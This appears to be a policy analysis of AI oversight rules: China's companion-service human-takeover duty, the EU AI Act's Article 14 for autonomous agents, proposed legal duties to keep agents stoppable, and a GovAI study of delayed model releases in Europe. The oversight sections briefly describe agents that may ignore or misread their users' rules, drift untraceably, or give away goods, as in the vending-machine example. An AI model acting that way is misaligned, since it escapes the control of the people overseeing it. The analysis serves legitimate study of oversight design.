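The draft's own wording, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), is narrower. When a user explicitly says they are going to kill or harm themselves, the provider must have a person take over the conversation and promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. For minors and elderly users, the provider must collect those contact details at registration.

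Five government departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. It is unclear whether they kept the takeover duty. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and the elderly. Human takeover is not mentioned, but it could easily have been left out of such a short summary. A company preparing to enter China should check the adopted text for the duty before deciding how many people to hire.

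The final rules cover fewer services than the draft, which applied to products and services that interact with users emotionally. The final version, translated into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the emotional interaction to be continuous. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules cover an app that plays a girlfriend or a late grandfather but not a customer service bot. They probably also exclude an agent that only books trips.

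贾 and 龙 (2026) point out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft did not limit its scope to Chinese providers and could be read to include services offered from abroad. The final version also applies to services for the public in China, wherever the provider is based.

To meet the draft's requirement, a foreign companion app would need software that recognises explicit statements of suicidal intent in Chinese, including slang. The app would then have to stop the model from replying and hand the conversation, with its history, to a trained person who speaks Chinese. That person would need the emergency contact's details and a procedure to follow if nobody answers.

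OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to a hypothetical app with 200,000 weekly users in China, staff would take over about 300 conversations a week. If each took 40 minutes, the work would total 200 hours. Seven employees could handle this average load if each had 32 hours a week for conversations after training, breaks and leave.

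Seven employees would not be enough, because crises also happen at night and can't wait for the day shift. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 504 hours a week, or 16 employees. A companion app may also attract lonelier users than ChatGPT does, and staff will have to check the software's false alarms.

The company runs the service itself, so a shortage of trained staff would directly delay the launch. ChatGPT was already officially unavailable in mainland China before the draft appeared, so the proposal did not cause its absence.

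Takeovers also have drawbacks for users. Someone who confides in a chatbot may not want a stranger to read the conversation, and a teenager who expects a call to their parents may say nothing. The argument for requiring takeovers is that a model's mistake in a crisis can be fatal, and that a trained person can stay with the user and send help. Data on how users behave after takeovers could help regulators learn which effect is larger, but nobody appears to have published any.

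### Can Article 14 work for fast agents?

Human takeover of a conversation is practical partly because the conversation moves only as fast as the user types. An agent, however, can take dozens of actions while its user is in a meeting. Scholars disagree about whether the override functions in Article 14 can work for agents. This matters mainly for agents that rank job applicants or assess borrowers.

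The main objection to Article 14 is that it presupposes a kind of control that people may not be able to exercise over an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve 40 items an hour at 30 seconds each, this would take 20 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer many of them herself.

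Reviewing the agent's work once a week would save her time, but she could discover a problem too late. For instance, each time the agent refused a meeting, its decision might look reasonable, even if the refusals together shut out most of her students. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act is based on the assumption that a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

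The paper's opening example shows how small mistakes can add up. Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation 5.

The objection is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every step, which Article 14 generally does not require. But a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene, would also struggle to follow an agent that has taken 200 steps since they last looked.

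One response is to require approval only for the actions that matter most. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver is asked only about certain actions, such as risky ones, while an observer can mainly watch and stop the agent. European payment law already works similarly, since a €640 purchase usually needs approval and a €12 one may not. This approach would probably have prevented the loss of the PlayStation, but it would have done little about the discounts because no single one was large enough to need approval.

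Baum and colleagues propose that people set limits before the agent starts. The research-group leader would write down rules, values and "escalation conditions" under which the agent must stop and ask. She might forbid it from sharing unpublished results, require it to pass on every message from a journalist, and limit how many students it may turn away in a week. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14 because she still influences the system while it is in use and steps in when a condition is met.

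The limit on refusals could catch the pattern that approval of individual actions would miss, but only if she had thought of it in advance. Baum and colleagues add that the system may translate her rules wrongly or not comply with them, and that she may not notice this in the records. They also hold that she is morally answerable for what the agent does, even without fault, because she could have taken precautions. That is reasonable for someone who configures an agent with care and knows what it can do, but harder to accept for a consumer who ticked three boxes in an app and could not have predicted the result.

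Limits are more dependable when they do not rely on the model to follow them. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's access rights outside the model. An agent with no access to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, however it interprets its instructions. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the provider of a hiring agent that drifts this way would have to restrict it or keep it off the EU market after December 2027, even if the provider spent extra months working on a stop button.

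Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, proposes a legal duty to keep agents interruptible. A stop button may not stop everything an agent has started, because the agent can depend on several companies' models, servers and accounts. Perez would require a working way to stop the agent at each of these points, emergency powers to order a halt at the level of computing infrastructure, and supervisors' access to the evidence they need. Perez examined 40 AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

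Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. The missing element was mostly the technical means to stop the system in the case of agents, and mostly legal authority in the case of informational and economic harms. These figures are rough because they depend on what people reported and how the models classified it, but they suggest that a law giving someone the power to stop an agent would achieve little unless providers also had to build the means to do it.

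It can be hard to define a safe state for an agent. Suppose a user stops one that is booking a holiday after it has paid for the flights but before it has reserved a hotel. Halting at once leaves the user with flights and no hotel, but letting the agent finish means it keeps spending after the user has told it to stop. A better design would pause all further payments, list what the agent has already bought and promised, and show which bookings the user can still cancel and by when. Building this for every kind of task the agent can do would be much more work for the provider than adding a stop button.

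## Delays to 375 language model releases in the EU and the UK

Dots and Muse both reached the EU weeks or months after the United States, and nobody outside the companies can say why. Patterns are easier to see across hundreds of launches. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It reports that 11% of the releases came to the EU late or not at all, mostly because of data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any of them.

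The study helps test the claim that override duties slow launches, because these releases had no such duty to meet. Article 14 does not apply before December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns automated decisions about people, and releasing a model is not in itself such a decision. The study therefore shows how often AI products came late to Europe for other reasons.

### What GovAI counted

The releases date from June 2018 to May 2026 and come from four American companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and counted models that never arrived. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

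Delays can differ between a model's web app, where people chat with it, and its application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect it to their own software. Claude 3 Opus was late in the EU on the web but not through the API.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or not at all | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, on the web only | None |

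The ranking in the last row is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

GovAI counts 68 delays and absences. Since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, the total appears to include EU and UK cases separately, so a model missing from both markets counts twice. Dividing 68 by 375 would therefore overstate the share of releases that were delayed or absent in at least one market. The percentages also count a short delay the same as a permanent absence.

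The earliest releases in the study came out a month after the GDPR took effect, so the researchers could not compare launches before and after the law. They relied on differences between markets and on what companies and regulators said at the time.

### Why data protection was the main cause

GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of these delays to the GDPR. In nine other cases, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fall into neither group in GovAI's summary.

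Public sources don't reliably show why a company delayed a release. Companies may prefer to blame regulation when their product is unfinished, or to say nothing while they are negotiating with a regulator. Even so, regulation would remain the main cause of most delays unless the researchers were wrong about at least 22 of the 56 cases.

The biggest difficulty was training on personal data. Companies train language models on huge numbers of web pages, which contain names, opinions and medical details of people who never agreed to this use. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data, and for years it was unclear which basis could cover training. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities jointly said that companies could sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests", provided they weighed these against the rights of the people concerned.

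Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. This is plausible, since a face or voice can identify someone even without a name.

The UK kept most of the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, much of the delay came from uncertainty about the law rather than its wording. Article 14 could cause similar delays until its guidelines and standard are available.

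Delays became rarer over time. GovAI suggests that the companies developed experienced compliance teams and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators made the rules clearer. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model in the study reached the EU and the UK on time. Some models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations.

By then, US restrictions may have been the more serious barrier. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its widely available model Fable. The US government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). A European firm that lost access to Fable that summer could easily have blamed the EU for a US decision.

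The improvement may not extend to agents such as Dots and Muse, which came out after the study ended.

### Claude 3 Opus arrives after 71 days

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on claude.ai and through its API on 4 March 2024. Verdict reported that the release covered 159 countries. The Decoder reported that people in the EU could use Claude only through the API or a VPN, which can hide a user's location.

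The website opened to EU users on 14 May, 71 days later. Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Europe* (2024) announced a free version and a subscription that included Opus for €18 a month plus tax.

Anthropic changed its legal arrangements for Europe but announced no change to the model. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* names its Irish subsidiary as the data controller (the organisation legally responsible for personal data) for users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It also sets a default retention period of 30 days. New terms took effect the day before the launch and made the Irish subsidiary the company that users contract with. An Irish base lets a company deal mainly with one data protection authority instead of one in each EU country.

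None of these changes gave users a new way to override Claude. Users in France could ignore a bad answer just as users in the United States could.

Heise's *Claude now also available in Europe* cites media reports that blamed the late arrival on Europe's stricter data protection rules. The new privacy terms fit that explanation. But British users already had access to the website, as The Independent reported, even though the UK's data protection rules were nearly the same and their contract was still with the American parent company. The text of the GDPR alone therefore can't have made an EU launch impossible.

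Canada also had to wait for Anthropic to launch there, which it did with the website, the app and the API together and Claude 3 Opus among the models. Canada has privacy laws too, so its wait does not rule out data protection as a cause. It does show that Anthropic was opening markets one after another, and that some countries outside the EU also had to wait.

The 71-day figure also depends on what one counts. Anthropic opened claude.ai to the United States and the UK in July 2023, and users in the EU waited about ten more months for the website. Every model added to the site during those months was late in the EU for the same reason. One decision about a website could therefore count as several delayed model releases, which makes the 68 cases less independent than they look.

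### Meta's assistant arrives with fewer features

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to postpone training its models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then halted the assistant's European launch over data protection concerns (Silicon UK, *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*).

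Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, after a delay of 18 months according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. At first the European version offered only text chat, without the image generation that Americans had. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data.

This was fully a market version, but it differed in what the assistant could produce and which data Meta had used to train it. The case therefore doesn't count as evidence about human override. It would if European law had made Meta add a button to undo the assistant's actions.

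Meta withheld other models entirely. In July 2024 it said it would not release a multimodal version of Llama, which works with images as well as text, in the EU, but planned to offer a text-only version there. TechRepublic reports that Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again without a European release.

Llama models are available for download, so Meta restricted their use in the EU through the licence, which gave companies based there no right to build on the multimodal models. EU customers could still use products that others had built with them. For example, a start-up in Lyon could not lawfully make a photo-search tool with Llama 4, but an American competitor could make one and sell it in Lyon. Withholding a model can therefore hurt a country's developers more than its consumers.

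GovAI's figures for Meta, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, are the highest of the four companies. Meta's social networks are probably part of the reason, since the company wanted to train on posts and photographs from millions of identifiable Europeans.

### A delay attributed to competition law

"European regulation" is too broad a label for the cause of these delays. Apple Intelligence, a set of tools for writing, summarising and making images, reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, criticised Apple's decision to delay the features.

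Mac users in the EU could already use Apple Intelligence in American English. The EU had designated the iPhone's operating system, but not the Mac's, as a platform under the competition law. The same AI features were available on Macs in the same countries, under the same data protection law and with the same user in charge. This supports Apple's account that the competition law was involved, though it does not show that the law left Apple no choice.

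| Product | Delay in the EU | Cause most often given | Difference on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web | 71 days | Data protection law | New contract and privacy terms; no announced change to the model |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | None | | |
| Meta AI | 18 months | Data protection law | Text chat only at first |
| Llama 4 | Not released to EU developers | Regulation in general | |
| Apple Intelligence, iPhone | About five months | Competition law | |

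Companies and journalists have also blamed the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) lists competition law as the reason cited for Apple's delays, the GDPR for Meta's and the AI Act for OpenAI's. It wrote this in November 2024, three months before the Act's first duties applied, so no duty under the Act could yet have prevented a launch. OpenAI may still have been preparing for those duties or waiting to see how authorities would interpret them.

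### What the study can say about the AI Act

GovAI's researchers are cautious in their claims about the EU AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten of the study's 96 months. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Figueiredo reports that the researchers think enforcement might create new barriers.

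Any delays caused by the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be weak evidence about the effect of human override requirements, because those rules do not include the override duty in Article 14. They require technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

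The study also covers models, while Article 14 applies to systems with particular uses. If a software firm built a CV ranker on an OpenAI model and released it in Germany four months late, that delay would not appear among the 375 releases. The finding that the AI Act caused no clear delay is therefore relevant to the release of new chatbots, but it is not evidence that override duties cause no delays.

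The study is more useful as a warning against attributing all later delays to Article 14. Suppose a researcher finds in 2028 that 15% of new hiring tools reached the EU later than the United States. Some of those delays might have happened without Article 14, because 11% of language model releases came late or not at all when no such duty existed, and hiring tools also process personal data. The researcher would need to compare these tools with similar software that is not high-risk, and preferably with the same firms' launches before December 2027. The recent decline in delays makes these comparisons more important, because an average for 2018 to 2026 may be too high a baseline for 2028.

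Markeviciute's article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* stretches the findings by opening with the claim that the rules are "stalling AI adoption". GovAI measured when models became available, not how many people used them. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules, a modest conclusion that the evidence supports.

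### What developers say about their own delays

A survey of more than 1,000 smaller technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States produced much higher figures. The research firm TechnoMetrica conducted it for ACT | The App Association, a trade group. In the EU and the UK, 58% of AI developers said regulation had delayed their launches, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply. Six in ten firms reported delayed access to the most advanced models.

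The association campaigns against the kind of rules the survey is about. In 2022 it confirmed that more than half of its funding came from Apple, which has a dispute with the EU over the Digital Markets Act. This is a reason to look closely at how the association presents the survey answers, though it doesn't make them false.

In the United States, 44% of developers also reported launch delays caused by regulation, even though the country has no general AI law like the EU's. The gap between the regions is therefore 14 percentage points, much smaller than the headline figure suggests. The gap in severity may be larger, since most of the affected American developers called their delays moderate.

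The survey and GovAI's study can both be right, because they measure different things. GovAI compared release dates in two markets, which anyone can check, while a developer who reports a delay has to guess when the product would otherwise have been ready. A delay to one widely used model also counts as only one release in GovAI's figures but may affect hundreds of firms in a survey.

The survey of developers includes small firms, while GovAI's four companies are among the richest in the world. A firm with eight employees may have to take time away from programming to read the law. The survey also covers products built on the models, which is where high-risk systems will appear.

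The published results do not separate human override from other duties. The group of firms that removed features would include both a firm that switched off automatic rejection in its hiring tool because of Article 22 and a firm that dropped face recognition from a photo app for privacy reasons. Only the first change concerns human override, and the results do not show how many firms made either change.

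The association's cost estimate, an average annual loss of $109,000 to $375,000 per firm in the EU and the UK, has a larger problem. Most of this loss is savings that firms supposedly missed because AI models came late. The calculation multiplies operating expenses of $1.75 million by four shares: the 85% of firms that save money with AI, the 60% that face delays, the 50% of savings assumed to depend on the delayed models, and the 70% assumed to remain lost after workarounds.

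0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.1785

The formula gives a loss of about $312,000 for a 12-month delay and $78,000 for a three-month delay, but it leaves out how much AI saves. It treats almost 18% of a firm's total expenses as lost savings, although the European firms in the same survey reported a median saving of 8.9%. Including that figure reduces the losses to about $28,000 and $7,000.

The rest of the estimate is lost revenue of $31,000 to $62,000 per firm, based on the assumption that firms which lost clients also lost 5 to 10% of their revenue. With the savings corrected and this part unchanged, the total falls to between $38,000 and $90,000 a year. Even that may be too high, because the association applies the 29% rate of client loss to every firm, when it appears to be a share of only the delayed developers.
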